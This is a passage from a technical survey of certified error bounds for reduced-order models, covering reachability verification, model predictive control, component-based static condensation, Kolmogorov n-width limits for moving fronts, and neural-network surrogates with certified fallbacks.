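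When the answer is undecided, Tran and colleagues add one state to the reduced model and try again. This can go on forever, for example if the full model's peak lies exactly at the limit.

### What the reduced models saved

Tran and colleagues ran SpaceEx on six full models and their reduced versions to compare the two. The times for the reduced models in this table include constructing each model and its error bound.

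| System | States, full model | Time, full model | States, smallest reduced model | Time, reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor control | 8 | 27 s | 4 | 18 s |
| Helicopter | 28 | 287 s | 10 | 81 s |
| Hospital building | 48 | 893 s | 6 | 44 s |
| Diffusion equation | 84 | over 2 hours | 6 | 402 s |
| Space station | 270 | over 2 hours | 10 | 85 s |
| Synthetic test system | 1,006 | over 2 hours | 10 | 83 s |

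A quick computation may not settle whether a system is safe. The building's output had to stay below 0.008, but the error bound for the six-state model was 0.012. Enlarging the unsafe set by that bound makes it start at −0.004, so it includes an output of zero, and a building at rest would count as potentially unsafe. With 25 states the bound was still 0.013, because nearly all of it came from the initial state.

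The method works better on the diffusion equation, where the limit on the output was 12. With six states, the tighter bound for the initial state was 0.033, and the formula with the Hankel values added 0.0000055 for the inputs. Both parts are proven, and together they are less than 0.3 percent of the limit. Computing the tighter bound took 370 of the 402 seconds.

Tran and colleagues also analyzed a pair of motors that switch direction periodically. They reduced the model from eight states to five and enlarged the elliptical unsafe regions by 57 percent in every direction, and the reachable set still avoided them. However, the input part of this error bound came from simulation, and the space station example shows why that matters.

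### A counterexample in the full model

For a 10-state reduced model of the space station, the formula gave an error bound of 1.7 for the inputs, about 3,400 times the limit of 0.0005. Keeping 25 states only reduced it to 0.47. Tran and colleagues instead simulated the error's response to a brief impulse and integrated its size, which gave a value of 0.00009 for the third output. Adding 0.00021 for the initial state brought the total to 0.0003, so the reduced model's output had to stay within ±0.0002. SpaceEx found that it did, and Tran and colleagues concluded that the full model was safe.

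Bak and Duggirala (2017), in *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*, analysed the full model. Their tool, Hylaa, uses the fact that a linear system's response to a combination of starting states and inputs is the same combination of its responses to each one separately. A modest number of simulations therefore describes the whole reachable set, and a linear program checks whether that set overlaps the unsafe set. After running for 83 seconds, Hylaa returned a starting state and a sequence of inputs that push the third output past 0.0005 at 13.71 seconds. A separate high-accuracy simulation confirmed the violation.

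The initial set, input ranges and limit were the same in both studies, so the safety proof from the reduced model must contain an error. If the reduced output stays within ±0.0002 and the error within 0.0003, the full output cannot pass 0.0005. Neither study identifies the faulty step, but the simulated error bound is an obvious candidate. Tran and colleagues warned that numerical errors can make such a bound too small and suggested adding a percentage as a margin, but the bound they used for the space station is just the sum of its two parts, with no margin added. Their simulated bound for the second output is also larger for the 25-state model (0.001) than for the 10-state model (0.000056), which is strange because keeping more states normally makes a model more accurate.

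The printed formula for the initial-state part may also be wrong, because it lacks a square root that appears in its proof. If the factor under the root is 0.01, the printed formula gives a bound ten times too small. It is unclear which version the program used.

Ordinary testing would probably have missed the violation. The benchmark's designers told Bak and Duggirala that they had chosen the limits from simulations with constant inputs, and Hylaa found no violation with constant inputs either. The inputs that cause the violation change in a complicated pattern. S-TaLiRo, a tool that searches for violations by repeated simulation, found none in 2,000 runs over four and a half hours.

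Hylaa's findings of safety are weaker than its counterexamples. It confirmed a wider limit of ±0.0007 for the space station, but only at time steps of 0.005 seconds and for inputs that stay constant within each step, so it could miss a violation between two steps. SpaceEx covers all times, but it produces a larger set and more false alarms.

Direct analysis soon became much faster. The method in *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (2018) covers all times and verified a circuit model with over 10,000 states in less than seven minutes, although it could not verify the space station this way. The algorithm in Bak's *Numerical Verification of 10000-dimensional Linear Systems 10000x Faster* reproduced Hylaa's verdicts on all nine benchmarks, including the counterexamples, and took 3.4 seconds on the largest. For a one-off check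 of a linear model of this size, reduction now offers little advantage.

### Control with a safety margin

Reduction is more useful when a controller has to run the model repeatedly. In model predictive control, the controller computes the best sequence of inputs over a short future horizon, applies the first input, and repeats the calculation at the next time step. With a full model of thousands of states, this can be too slow. A reduced model is fast enough, but a plan that keeps the reduced model just inside a limit might push the real system past it.

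Lorenzetti, Pavone and colleagues solve this with the same margin used in verification. In *Error Bounds for Reduced Order Model Predictive Control* (2019), they bound the error in each constrained quantity and tighten the constraints by that amount. If the limit is 1.00 and the error is at most 0.05, the controller may plan only up to 0.95. The control inputs also need a margin, because feedback makes the inputs the system receives differ from the planned ones.

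A wide margin makes the controller overcautious, so the bound has to be tight. *Linear Reduced Order Model Predictive Control* (2020) divides the error into an old part, from disturbances before a chosen time, and a recent part. If the error shrinks by 10 percent per step, only about 0.003 percent of an old error remains after 100 steps. An old error of up to 10 would then contribute less than 0.0003, so a crude bound on the old part is good enough.

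For the recent part, they search for the worst sequence of disturbances for each constraint. This gives a tighter bound than multiplying worst-case growth factors step by step, which can overestimate the error enormously, as in the time-dependent flows. Counting more steps as recent shrinks the crude part of the bound but makes the search larger.

### Models from data and nonlinear equations

All the bounds so far start from known matrices A, B and C. *Model Order Reduction from Data with Certification* (2025) instead constructs both the reduced model and its simulation function from data. The guarantee still limits the distance between the outputs of the original system and the reduced model, so it can support proofs of safety and of more complex requirements, such as reaching a target while avoiding an obstacle. The paper tests the method on five benchmarks. A model built from data can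 thus have a proven error bound, but this proof assumes that the original system is linear.

In *Certified Reachable Sets for Nonlinear Reaction–Diffusion Systems*, Ouchdiri, Maghenem and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to nonlinear equations with uncertain parameters. They study reaction–diffusion equations, which describe substances that spread and react with each other. They discretise the equations with finite elements and reduce the result by proper orthogonal decomposition, which extracts the dominant patterns from simulated solutions. They then compute the reachable set of the reduced model.

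They bound the errors from both the reduction and the finite element mesh, for all parameter values in the chosen range. Enlarging the reduced model's reachable set by both bounds gives a set that contains every reachable state of the original differential equation. For the space station, even a correct bound would have covered only the reduced model's distance from the 270-state model.

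## Structures assembled from precomputed components

Each reduced model described so far represents one structure with fixed parts and connections. A bridge designer may want to vary the height and stiffness of every pillar separately, or remove a pillar altogether. Huynh, Knezevic and Patera (2013), in *A Static Condensation Reduced Basis Element Method*, give about 25 varying inputs as the practical limit for a standard reduced model. Building such a model also requires solving the full model of the entire structure many times.

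Huynh and colleagues' method prepares the parts of a structure in advance. The engineer builds a library of components, such as a pillar and an arch, each with a few varying inputs, and then connects copies of them at interfaces called ports. A structure assembled this way can have around a hundred inputs, although no component has more than a handful. Engineers have divided structures into components since the 1960s, but they usually described each interior by its vibration modes. Huynh and colleagues use a reduced basis for each interior, so one library pillar covers a range of heights. Researchers have also applied the method to heat exchangers, which consist of many connected pipes, and to musical instruments and mufflers. A muffler can be treated as a collection of waveguides, or ducts that carry sound.

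### Eliminating the interiors

A component affects its neighbours only through its ports, so its interior can be solved separately. Take a bar whose ports are its two ends, with temperatures a and b there and m at a single interior point. Suppose heat flows at the rate 2(a − m) from the first port to the interior point and 2(m − b) from there to the second port. If there is no heat source inside, the two rates are equal, so m = (a + b)/2. Heat then enters the bar through the first port at the rate a − b, which can be computed from the port temperatures alone.

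Now connect three of these bars, hold the outer ends at zero and supply one unit of heat per second at the first joint. If x and y are the temperatures at the joints, the heat balance there gives

(x − 0) + (x − y) = 1 and (y − x) + (y − 0) = 0.

These are the same two equations as for the heated rod at the beginning. Eliminating the interiors, which engineers call static condensation, reduced five unknowns to two without loss of accuracy.

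Real components have thousands of interior unknowns and dozens at each port. The method then takes four steps:

1. Describe the values on each port as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, called port modes.
2. For each mode, compute how the interior responds when one port follows that pattern and the others stay at zero. The library stores a small reduced model for each of these responses.
3. Use the responses to compute a small matrix for each component, which relates its port values to the heat flows or forces at its ports.
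4. Add these matrices together wherever ports meet, and solve for the port values of the whole structure.

Small interior errors cause much smaller errors in the matrices. For the bar, the method computes the matrix from the energy 2(a − m)² + 2(m − b)². With a = 1 and b = 0, the correct interior temperature is 0.50 and the energy is 1. If the reduced model returns 0.51, the energy is 1.0004. Huynh and colleagues prove that the error in each matrix entry is at most the product of two interior error bounds.

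They tested the method on a stack of six stems and five plates that conduct heat, with 38 inputs in total. The assembled system had 300 unknowns instead of 38,900, and a query took 0.72 seconds. Solving the full model took 191 seconds, but they point out that a conventional solver would have been faster than the one they used. When they changed the width of one plate, they had to recompute only that plate, and the query took 0.15 seconds. In a longer stack, they modelled a crack by disconnecting a stem from a plate. This required no new preparation, and the relative error bound was about 1 percent.

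### Fewer unknowns at the ports

In three-dimensional structures, the ports themselves can have too many unknowns. *Port Reduction in Parametrized Component Static Condensation* (Eftang and Patera, 2013) therefore keeps only the port modes likely to matter. The solution at a port depends on the two components that meet there and on the values at their other ports. The training algorithm connects two components, chooses their inputs and the values at their other ports at random, and records the solution at the shared port. After many repetitions, proper orthogonal decomposition condenses these solutions into a few port modes.

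The training uses only pairs of components, so the engineer can still combine components in any compatible arrangement. In one elasticity example, training on 500 random samples reduced the 108 unknowns at each port to 30 modes. Six of these modes represent rigid motions of the port, which every elastic component must be able to follow.

*Static condensation optimal port/interface reduction and error estimation for structural health monitoring* constructs port modes that give the smallest possible approximation error for a given number of modes. The 2018 paper also shows numerically that modes built for one geometry can remain useful after a large change, such as a newly detected defect. The method only works for linear equations, because eliminating the interiors relies on adding up separate responses.

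### Why component errors add up badly

An error bound for the whole structure has to combine the errors of all the component matrices. Let λ̃ be the smallest eigenvalue of the assembled matrix and σ an upper limit on that matrix's error. If heat or force enters only at the ports, and the model keeps all port modes, the bound of Huynh and colleagues becomes

relative error in the port values ≤ σ / (λ̃ − σ).

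The numerator is an upper bound on the residual that the matrix error can cause. The denominator is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the exact matrix, since an error of size σ can lower an eigenvalue by at most σ. If σ ≥ λ̃, there is no error bound.

If the matrix of component i has an error of at most εᵢ, their formula for σ is

σ² = 2(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + εₙ²).

If a library bar uses m = 0.51a + 0.49b instead of the correct average, its matrix is exactly 1.0004 times the correct one, and the formula of Huynh and colleagues gives ε = 0.0008. In a chain of such bars with both ends held at zero, every port temperature is about 0.04 percent too low, regardless of the chain's length. The error bound, however, depends strongly on the length.

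| Bars in the chain | Smallest eigenvalue | σ | Relative error bound | True relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.0020 | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.0036 | 3.8% | 0.04% |
| 30 | 0.011 | 0.0062 | 130% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 0.00099 | 0.011 | none | 0.04% |

σ grows with the square root of the number of bars. The eigenvalue causes more trouble, because it falls roughly with the square of that number: the middle of a long chain is far from the fixed ends.

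For the rod, the bound is pessimistic because it depends only on the size of each component's error, so it must also cover other faulty libraries with the same ε. One such library could use m = 0.51a + 0.51b. A bar with both ends at temperature 1 would then have an interior temperature of 1.02 and behave as if it were leaking heat. In a chain of 100 bars, these leaks would reduce the response to the smoothest heating pattern to less than 40 percent of its correct value. Bounds can be pessimistic for the same reason in any large model built from separately certified parts, including the world models in some AI safety proposals.

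Using more information about each component's error tightens the bound. For the stack of stems and plates, the simple bound was about 5,370 times the true error. Huynh and colleagues also derived a bound that weights each component's errors by that component's port values, instead of using one number for the whole structure. This bound was 324 times the true error.

The bounds were tighter for a model of a bridge with twelve pillars and twelve arches, similar to the Pont du Gard, a Roman aqueduct in France. The simple bound had an effectivity of 34 and the weighted bound 17. Even the simple bound put the error in the displacement of one arch below 0.2 percent. The size of a structure alone therefore doesn't determine how loose a bound is.

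### Smetana's bound for interiors and ports

In *A new certification framework for the port reduced static condensation reduced basis element method*, Smetana (2015) combines the errors from interiors and reduced ports without requiring the matrix error to be small. She uses the residual in each component for the interiors and the balance of heat or force for the ports. In the full model, heat that leaves one component through a port enters the next. A model with reduced ports enforces this balance only for the modes it keeps, so the remaining imbalance, or jump, indicates how much the missing modes matter.

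If Jₚ is the size of the jump at port p and Rᵢ the scaled residual in component i, her bound is

error ≤ (c/α) [c_t √(sum of all Jₚ²) + c₂ √(sum of all Rᵢ²)].

Here, α is the coercivity constant of the whole structure. The constant c_t limits a solution's size at a component's ports relative to its size in the component. The constants c and c₂ convert between two ways of measuring the solution.

The bound takes the square root of the sum of the squared residuals, so ten equal residuals combine to about 3.2 times one of them rather than ten times. Smetana can add squares because she chooses the port responses to be orthogonal to the interior functions in each library component, so the two parts cannot cancel. Stretching a component can break this orthogonality, and the bound then includes an extra factor that depends on the shape.

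The constants still depend on the size of the structure. For beams joined end to end, c grows in proportion to the total length. In heat conduction, α is at least 0.5 for all her test structures. In elasticity, α falls from 0.00069 for two beams to 0.00011 for five, because a long beam bends easily.

Smetana tested heat conduction on five connected beams, using 7 modes per port instead of 81. When the relative error was about one millionth, the bound was about one ten-thousandth, an effectivity of roughly 100. The bound was rigorous because she could prove limits on all its constants. The separate jumps and residuals, which indicate where the error comes from, were largest near the heated end, where the temperature changes fastest, so a user would know to add modes there. For a tolerance of 1 percent, 11 basis functions per interior response were enough according to the bound, and using only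 that many cut the query time by about 40 percent. Computing the bound took about three quarters of the query time.

For elastic beams, Smetana describes the effectivities as "rather high" and attributes them to the small coercivity constant. For two beams she set this constant to 0.00023, and dividing by it multiplies a residual by more than 4,000. A query for five beams, including the error calculation, took 0.4 seconds, compared with about 15 seconds for the full model.

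The elasticity results also lack a guarantee. Smetana approximated α by the smallest eigenvalue of the reduced model's assembled matrix and left a rigorous lower limit outside the scope of the paper. Her figures for two beams show why this matters:

| Basis functions per interior response | Approximate α, standard version | Approximate α, cheaper version | True α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0029 | 0.0035 | 0.00069 |
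| 2 | 0.00049 | −0.0017 | 0.00069 |
| 3 | 0.00023 | 0.00022 | 0.00069 |
| 10 | 0.00023 | 0.00023 | 0.00069 |

With one basis function, the approximate constant is four to five times too large, so the calculated error limit is too small by the same factor. The negative value does indicate that the model is poor. With three or more basis functions, the approximation is about a third of the true value, which makes the limit safe but looser. There is no proof that the approximation will not exceed the true value for another structure, so the result is an error estimate, not a guaranteed bound.

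### A digital twin of a drone

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular object that its operator keeps up to date with sensor data. Kapteyn, Knezevic, Willcox and colleagues built one for a drone with a 12-foot wingspan. Knezevic co-founded Akselos, which sells component-based simulation software, and Akselos staff worked on the drone's reduced structural model. The model's library contains intact and damaged versions of the aircraft's components, so the twin can represent a damaged wing by swapping an intact component for a damaged one.

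*From Physics-Based Models to Predictive Digital Twins via Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) trains a classifier on simulations with the library models, then uses it to choose the model that best matches the sensor readings. Once the twin has a new estimate of the wing's condition, the drone can replan its mission to reduce the load on the structure. *A Probabilistic Graphical Model Foundation for Enabling Predictive Digital Twins at Scale* (2020) instead assigns probabilities to the possible damage states and updates them as measurements arrive. It calibrates the twin with experiments on a real drone, but the damage in flight is simulated.

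It is unclear whether the drone's twin computed guaranteed error bounds, error estimates or neither. A guarantee was possible in principle, because the bound of Huynh and colleagues also applies to elastic structures if the model keeps all port modes and the component errors are small enough. With fewer port modes, they can bound the error in the smallest eigenvalue only by assuming that the computed value is not closer to the second-smallest one, which they call plausible but not certain. Smetana's method avoids this assumption but uses an unproven coercivity constant for elasticity. If the twin used either method with reduced ports, it had an error estimate rather than a guaranteed bound.

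No such bound covers the choice of damage state. If the classifier selects the wrong state, or the library doesn't contain the actual damage, the error in the predicted stresses can far exceed the bound. The probabilities in the later model can represent uncertainty about which library state is correct, but they depend on assumptions about sensor noise and cannot account for kinds of damage missing from the library.

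## Moving fronts, which no small linear basis captures

Every reduced model described so far adds up stored functions with adjustable weights. This works badly when a sharp front, such as a shock wave or a flame, travels through the domain. Averaging two smooth temperature fields usually gives another plausible one, but averaging two fronts at different places gives two half-height fronts instead of one full-height front between them. An error bound can still be valid here, but the reduced model may need so many functions that it saves no computing time.

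### The best possible basis

The Kolmogorov n-width measures how well any basis of n functions could do. Let M be the set of all solutions that arise as the inputs and time vary. The width is

d_n(M) = inf_V sup_u inf_v ‖u − v‖,

where V ranges over all linear spaces of dimension n, u over the solutions in M and v over the functions in V. The inner infimum is the error of the best approximation to one solution. The supremum picks the solution with the largest such error, and the outer infimum picks the space that makes this worst error smallest. No reduced model with n fixed basis functions can have a worst-case error below d_n.

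For diffusion problems, the width falls quickly as n grows. Ohlberger and Rave (2015), in *Reduced Basis Methods*, prove that it is at most C exp(−c n^(1/Q)) for coercive problems whose equations are a weighted sum of Q fixed terms. Their proof expands the solution as a power series in the weights. The coefficients are fixed functions that can serve as a basis, and cutting the series off after a few terms leaves only a small error. With Q = 1, doubling n squares the exponential factor, for example from 0.01 to 0.0001. *On the Optimality of Reduced-Order Models for Band Structure Computations* (2026) gives the general principle that the width falls faster when the solution depends more smoothly on the inputs.

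Engineers can come close to this rate in practice by repeatedly adding to the basis the solution with the largest error bound. The error then also falls near-exponentially, although with worse constants.

### A step moving across an interval

Let u_p be the function on the interval from 0 to 1 that equals 1 to the left of p and 0 to the right. As p increases, the step moves across the interval. The size of a function here is the square root of the integral of its square. Four steps show that no basis of n functions can represent all positions of the front well:

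1. Cut the interval into 2n equal pieces. For each piece, take the function that equals 1 there and 0 elsewhere. It is the difference of two steps, with fronts at the two ends of the piece.
2. These 2n functions don't overlap, so they are orthogonal. Each has size 1/√(2n).
3. An n-dimensional space can capture, on average, at most half the squared size of 2n such functions. It therefore misses at least one of them by 1/√2 of its size, which is 1/(2√n).
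4. Since that function is the difference of two steps, the space must miss at least one of the two steps by half as much, or 1/(4√n).

Ohlberger and Rave give a lower bound twice as large for this example, but they treat the pieces themselves as solutions and skip the last step. The constant 1/4 agrees with the proof in *Decay of the Kolmogorov N-width for wave problems* (Greif and Urban, 2019).

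An ordinary mesh is almost as accurate as the best basis. With n equal cells and a constant value in each, only the cell that contains the front has any error, and this error is at most 1/(2√n).

| Basis functions | Worst error, best possible basis | Worst error, plain mesh |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | at least 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 2,500 | at least 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 250,000 | at least 0.0005 | 0.001 |

For a moving front, reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many basis functions. Even the best linear basis can at most halve the error of a mesh with as many cells as the basis has functions.

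Greif and Urban study a wave equation in which an initial jump splits into two fronts that move apart at a variable speed. They treat the wave's whole history as a single function of space and time, but the width is still at least 1/(4√n), so a space-time formulation doesn't remove the difficulty. They add that a continuous but steep front leads to the same slow decay. For a smooth front of fixed thickness, the slow decay can last only until the basis is fine enough to resolve the front, after which the error falls quickly.

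The error bound stays valid for any number of basis functions n, but the time to solve the reduced model grows with the cube of n, and the time to compute the residual with its square. Using a hundred times as many functions therefore makes the solution take a million times as long and the residual ten thousand times as long. *Nonlinear model reduction for transport-dominated problems* (2026) calls this limit on linear methods the Kolmogorov barrier. In transport-dominated problems, the solution mainly moves and spreads little.

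Splitting the basis into many small ones, each for a short time span or a narrow range of inputs, makes individual queries faster, but Ohlberger and Rave point out that an error of ε still requires about 1/ε² functions in total. They consider this feasible in one dimension, where a single simulation can contain every position of the front, but think that preparing the bases would take too much computation in higher dimensions.

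### Shifting the basis with the front

A single step function, shifted to the right place, reproduces every u_p exactly. Black, Schulze and Unger (2019), in *Projection-Based Model Reduction with Dynamically Transformed Modes*, build reduced models on this idea. In the simplest version they approximate the solution by

z(x, t) ≈ w₁(t) φ₁(x − p(t)) + … + w_r(t) φ_r(x − p(t)),

where the φ's are stored functions. The weights w and the shift p are both unknown, so the model needs one more equation than usual. Black and colleagues obtain it by choosing the rates of change of w and p that make the residual as small as possible at each moment.

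This model has an error bound if the full model is linear, z′ = A z. The error then obeys the same equation as the solution, with the residual as an additional source, and therefore

‖error at time t‖ ≤ C exp(ωt) (‖initial error‖ + t × largest residual).

The constants C and ω limit how much the full model can amplify a disturbance. They don't depend on the stored functions or the shift. The published theorem squares the initial error in this formula, which can make the bound too small, but its proof supports the version given here.

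On a periodic interval, C and ω are easy to find for advection–diffusion, where a current carries a substance that also spreads. The current moves an error without changing its size, and diffusion can only shrink it, so C = 1 and ω = 0. With an initial error of 0.001 and a residual of at most 0.01, the error at time 1 is at most 0.011. A moving basis can therefore have a fully computable error bound. The theorem requires smooth functions, so it covers steep fronts but not true jumps.

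In their advection–diffusion test, two shifted functions were about as accurate as 11 fixed ones. The relative error was 0.43 percent when both functions shared one shift and 3.6 percent when each had its own. With separate shifts, the weight of the second function nearly vanished midway through the simulation, and a function's shift cannot be determined when its weight is zero. A wave equation needs separate shifts because its two waves run in opposite directions, and in that test two functions gave a relative error of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

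Black and colleagues also tested the viscous Burgers equation on a grid of 200 points. Seven functions with a shared shift represented the full model's solution with an error of 0.44 percent. A reduced model with seven fixed functions had an error of 21 percent, and it took 32 fixed functions to reduce the error to 0.35 percent. The error fell sixtyfold, much more than the roughly twofold drop expected for a true jump. Viscosity gives the front a finite thickness, which 32 functions can evidently resolve.

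The error bound doesn't apply to this test because Burgers' equation is nonlinear, and Black and colleagues leave extending it to future work. They compute all their reported errors by comparison with the full model or an exact solution. They never evaluate the bound, even for the linear problems, so its effectivity is unknown.

The user also has to know roughly how the fronts move. *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* (2026) describes related registration methods, which compute a deformation of the domain that lines up the fronts in different solutions.

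### A neural network as the decoder

In *Model reduction of dynamical systems on nonlinear manifolds using deep convolutional autoencoders*, Lee and Carlberg (2018) learn the nonlinear representation from data with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses a full state, such as the values at all mesh points, into a few coordinates, and the decoder reconstructs the state from them.

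The reduced model keeps the governing equations. At each time step, a solver finds the coordinates whose decoded state leaves the smallest residual in the full model's equations. The Kolmogorov width would limit the accuracy of a network that predicts coefficients in a fixed basis, but it doesn't limit the decoder's accuracy, because the decoder is nonlinear.

Lee and Carlberg tested this on Burgers' equation without viscosity, using a full model with 256 unknowns and two varying inputs. They trained the autoencoder on 80 simulations and tested the reduced model on two new input pairs. With five coordinates, its relative error was about 0.1 percent. With five fixed functions, the error was about 10 percent, even for the best basis computed from the test solution itself. With 50 fixed functions, it was still above 0.1 percent. The autoencoder model's error was below 1 percent even with only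 five training simulations.

Other problems need more coordinates. For a Burgers problem with two velocity components, the autoencoder in *Compatible by Construction* (2026) reconstructed states from 200 held-out simulations. The measured errors, which are not error bounds, were about 3 percent with 20 coordinates per component and about 1 percent with 45.

Lee and Carlberg do prove an error bound for their reduced model. Suppose the full model is x′ = f(x), and let κ be its Lipschitz constant, so that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ κ‖x − y‖ for all states. For the time-stepping scheme used in the Burgers test, the bound becomes

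e_n ≤ (r_n + e_{n−1}) / (1 − κΔt),

where e_n is the error after n steps, r_n the size of the residual at that step and Δt the length of the step. It requires κΔt < 1. As with the rod, the bound doesn't depend on how the network produced its answer.

The difficulty is κ, which is as large for decay as for growth. For y′ = −10y, κ is 10, although every error shrinks. In the Burgers test, the solution behind the front is at least 4.25 and the mesh cells are 0.39 wide, so κ is at least about 2 × 4.25 / 0.39, or 22. The theorem would then require time steps shorter than about 0.046, but Lee and Carlberg used 0.07. Strictly, κ exists for Burgers' equation only if one limits the range of states, because f is quadratic.

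Shorter steps would not make the bound useful, because over the simulated time of 35 the growth factor would approach exp(22 × 35), a number with more than 300 digits. Users can compute both κ and the residual, but in this example only the residual is useful, as an estimate of the error.

A sharper stability constant, like the one for natural convection, would tighten the error bound. The successive constraint method computes such constants quickly because the approximate flow is a weighted sum of fixed functions. A neural decoder doesn't produce such a sum, so a rigorous constant might require an eigenvalue computation on the full mesh at every time step.

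Computing time is also a concern, because each step of Lee and Carlberg's method evaluates the decoder and the residual on the whole mesh. *Nonlinear Model Order Reduction of Dynamical Systems in Process Engineering* (2025) lists slow evaluation, long training and only moderate accuracy among the drawbacks of standard dense autoencoders.

### Bounds that assume successful training

Recent theory also studies the best a nonlinear decoder could achieve. *Model order reduction via Lie groups* (2025) discusses the Lipschitz width, which replaces the linear spaces in the Kolmogorov width with decoders whose output changes by at most γ times the change in their coordinates. For the moving step, no finite γ allows an exact decoder if the front's position is the only coordinate. Shifting the front by 0.0001 changes the function by 0.01, which is 100 times the shift. Shifting it by 0.000001 changes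 the function by 0.001, which is 1,000 times the shift, and this ratio grows without limit as the shift shrinks.

Error analyses of trained models need further assumptions. *A New Adaptive Deep Learning based Reduced Order Model* (2026) treats parabolic equations, such as the equation for time-dependent heat conduction. It first projects the solutions onto a linear basis, then assumes that a pair of maps can compress the result without loss. For two inputs, this compression would need at most seven coordinates. Even if such maps exist, training may not find them. For a moving front, the linear basis would also have to be large.

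*Model reduction of parametric ordinary differential equations via autoencoders* (2025) derives an error bound that assumes enough training data, a suitable network architecture and training that reaches the global minimum of the loss. In practice, users can't confirm the last condition for a deep network, because a low training loss doesn't prove that no lower one exists. The theorem helps explain when the method should converge, but it doesn't give a guaranteed bound on the error of a particular answer.

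## A learned surrogate that falls back on a certified model

A learned surrogate can give guaranteed answers, even when nobody can prove that its training succeeded, if a program bounds the error of each prediction and switches to a slower model whenever the bound is too large. Haasdonk, Kleikamp and colleagues (2022) developed this approach in *A new certified hierarchical and adaptive RB-ML-ROM surrogate model for parametrized PDEs* for equations such as those for time-dependent heat conduction. Their program combines a learned surrogate, a reduced model and the full model, and builds the first two while it answers queries.

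The user chooses a tolerance ε. For each query, the program tries up to three models:

1. The learned surrogate predicts the weights of the basis functions at every time step, and the program computes the error bound for this prediction. If the bound is at most ε, the program returns the predicted output.
2. Otherwise it solves the reduced model and computes the bound again. If the bound is now at most ε, the program returns this answer and keeps the solution as training data.
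3. Otherwise it solves the full model and adds the new solution to the basis. The enlarged reduced model reproduces that solution to within ε, so the program returns the reduced model's answer. It then retrains the surrogate, which now has more weights to predict.

Every answer lies within ε of the full model's answer, even if the surrogate is bad. Poor training only sends more queries to the slower models.

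### Why the old bound covers the new prediction

For these equations, the bound on the output error is

(‖s‖ / α) × √(Δt (‖R₁‖² + ‖R₂‖² + …)),

where R_k is the residual at time step k, Δt the length of a step and α the coercivity constant. The factor ‖s‖ limits how strongly the output can respond to a change in the solution. As with the heated rod, the bound holds for any approximate solution, so Haasdonk and colleagues could apply it unchanged to the surrogate's prediction.

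Predicting basis weights also makes the bound quick to compute. The residual of a weighted sum of basis functions is a weighted sum of fixed pieces, whose inner products the program computes in advance. The time for each check then doesn't depend on the size of the mesh, whereas it does with Lee and Carlberg's neural decoder. For a network that predicts only the output, one could still bound the error by comparing its output with the reduced model's, but that requires solving the reduced model for every query.

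The disadvantage is that the surrogate has the limits of a linear basis, which would have to be large to represent a moving front. If solutions change too abruptly with the inputs, the program keeps returning to the full model, so its answers are correct but come no faster than the full model's.

The formula also has no term for an error in the initial state. The reduced model starts from the correct state whenever the basis contains it, but a network might not. For example, if x′ = −x and x(0) = 0, the prediction 0.1 exp(−t) satisfies the equation, so its residual is zero, but it starts with an error of 0.1. Replacing the first predicted state with the correct one solves the problem, because any mismatch then appears in the next residual. *Multi-fidelity Learning of Reduced Order Models for Parabolic PDE Constrained Optimization* (Klein and Ohlberger, 2025) instead requires the learned solution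 to start at exactly zero. Kernel models, which predict with a weighted sum of functions centred on the training inputs, meet this requirement automatically if all their training solutions start at zero.

### Where the time goes

Suppose the program receives 10,000 queries. The surrogate and its error bound take 1 millisecond per query, the reduced model takes 10 milliseconds for each of the 500 queries that fail the first check, and the full model takes 10 seconds for each of the 50 that fail the second. The total is 10 + 5 + 500 = 515 seconds, compared with 100,000 seconds if the full model handled every query. The 50 full solves take up 97 percent of the time, so a faster network would barely reduce the total. If a looser bound caused 100 queries to reach the full model instead of 50, the total would nearly double.

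This calculation leaves out training, which mattered in the experiments of Haasdonk and colleagues. They estimated the average temperature of a room from 10,000 random combinations of 28 inputs, which set the conductivities of the building's walls and doors and the power of its heaters. The full model had 321,206 unknowns and took 216 seconds per query on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for the reduced model and 2.1 seconds for the neural network.

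The program solved the full model only for the first 12 queries. It trained the network after about every 200 new reduced solutions.

| Training run | Training time | Queries the network then answered |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0% |
| First | 1,231 s | 35.9% |
| Second | 1,257 s | 59.4% |
| Third | 3,692 s | 97.6% |

At these average speeds, the full model alone would have needed 25 days. The full and reduced models together would have needed about 14 hours, and adding the network would have cut this to about 9 hours. The 9 hours include training the network but not extending the basis. Most of the saving came from the reduced model. Haasdonk and colleagues expect the network to help more in simulations with more time steps, because it can predict all steps at once, while the reduced model must compute them in order.

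The tolerance of 0.05 applied to the root-mean-square error in the room's temperature curve over the whole simulated time. The experiment averaged the temperature over only the last tenth of that time, so the error in that average could be up to 0.05/√0.1, or about 0.16. The same limit applies to the surrogate error in the estimated mean over all 10,000 samples. It doesn't cover the sampling error, which comes from using a finite number of random inputs.

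### Optimisers and wrong minima

An optimiser uses each answer to choose the next input, so it tends to move towards inputs where the surrogate's error makes the result look better than it is. In a second experiment, Haasdonk and colleagues simulated a chemical flowing past a reactive coating. They searched for the two inputs, one for the reaction speed and one for the flow, that reproduce a given concentration curve at the outlet.

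With a small full model of 2,121 unknowns, the search converged at a tolerance of 0.0125 but not at 0.015. At 0.015 it was still about 22 percent away from the correct inputs after 403 evaluations. Every answer was within the tolerance, but the errors were large enough to keep the search from finding the minimum. Haasdonk and colleagues saw no way to know the right tolerance in advance, so they started with a loose one and tightened it tenfold whenever progress stalled.

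Haasdonk and colleagues then used this strategy with a full model of about two million unknowns, which took 3.4 hours per solve. The search finished in just under 24 hours, compared with an estimated 22 days for the full model alone. It used the full model 4 times, the reduced model 22 times and a kernel surrogate 131 times, for a total of 157 evaluations. The surrogate saved only about as much time as its training took, and they concede that the full and reduced models would have been enough.

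### Certified trust regions

Certified trust-region optimisation uses the error bound to limit where the optimiser searches. *A certified trust region reduced basis approach to PDE-constrained optimization* (Qian, Grepl, Veroy and Willcox, 2017) develops a version for reduced-basis models. The trust region contains the inputs at which the error bound on the objective, the quantity to minimise, is a small enough fraction of the objective's value.

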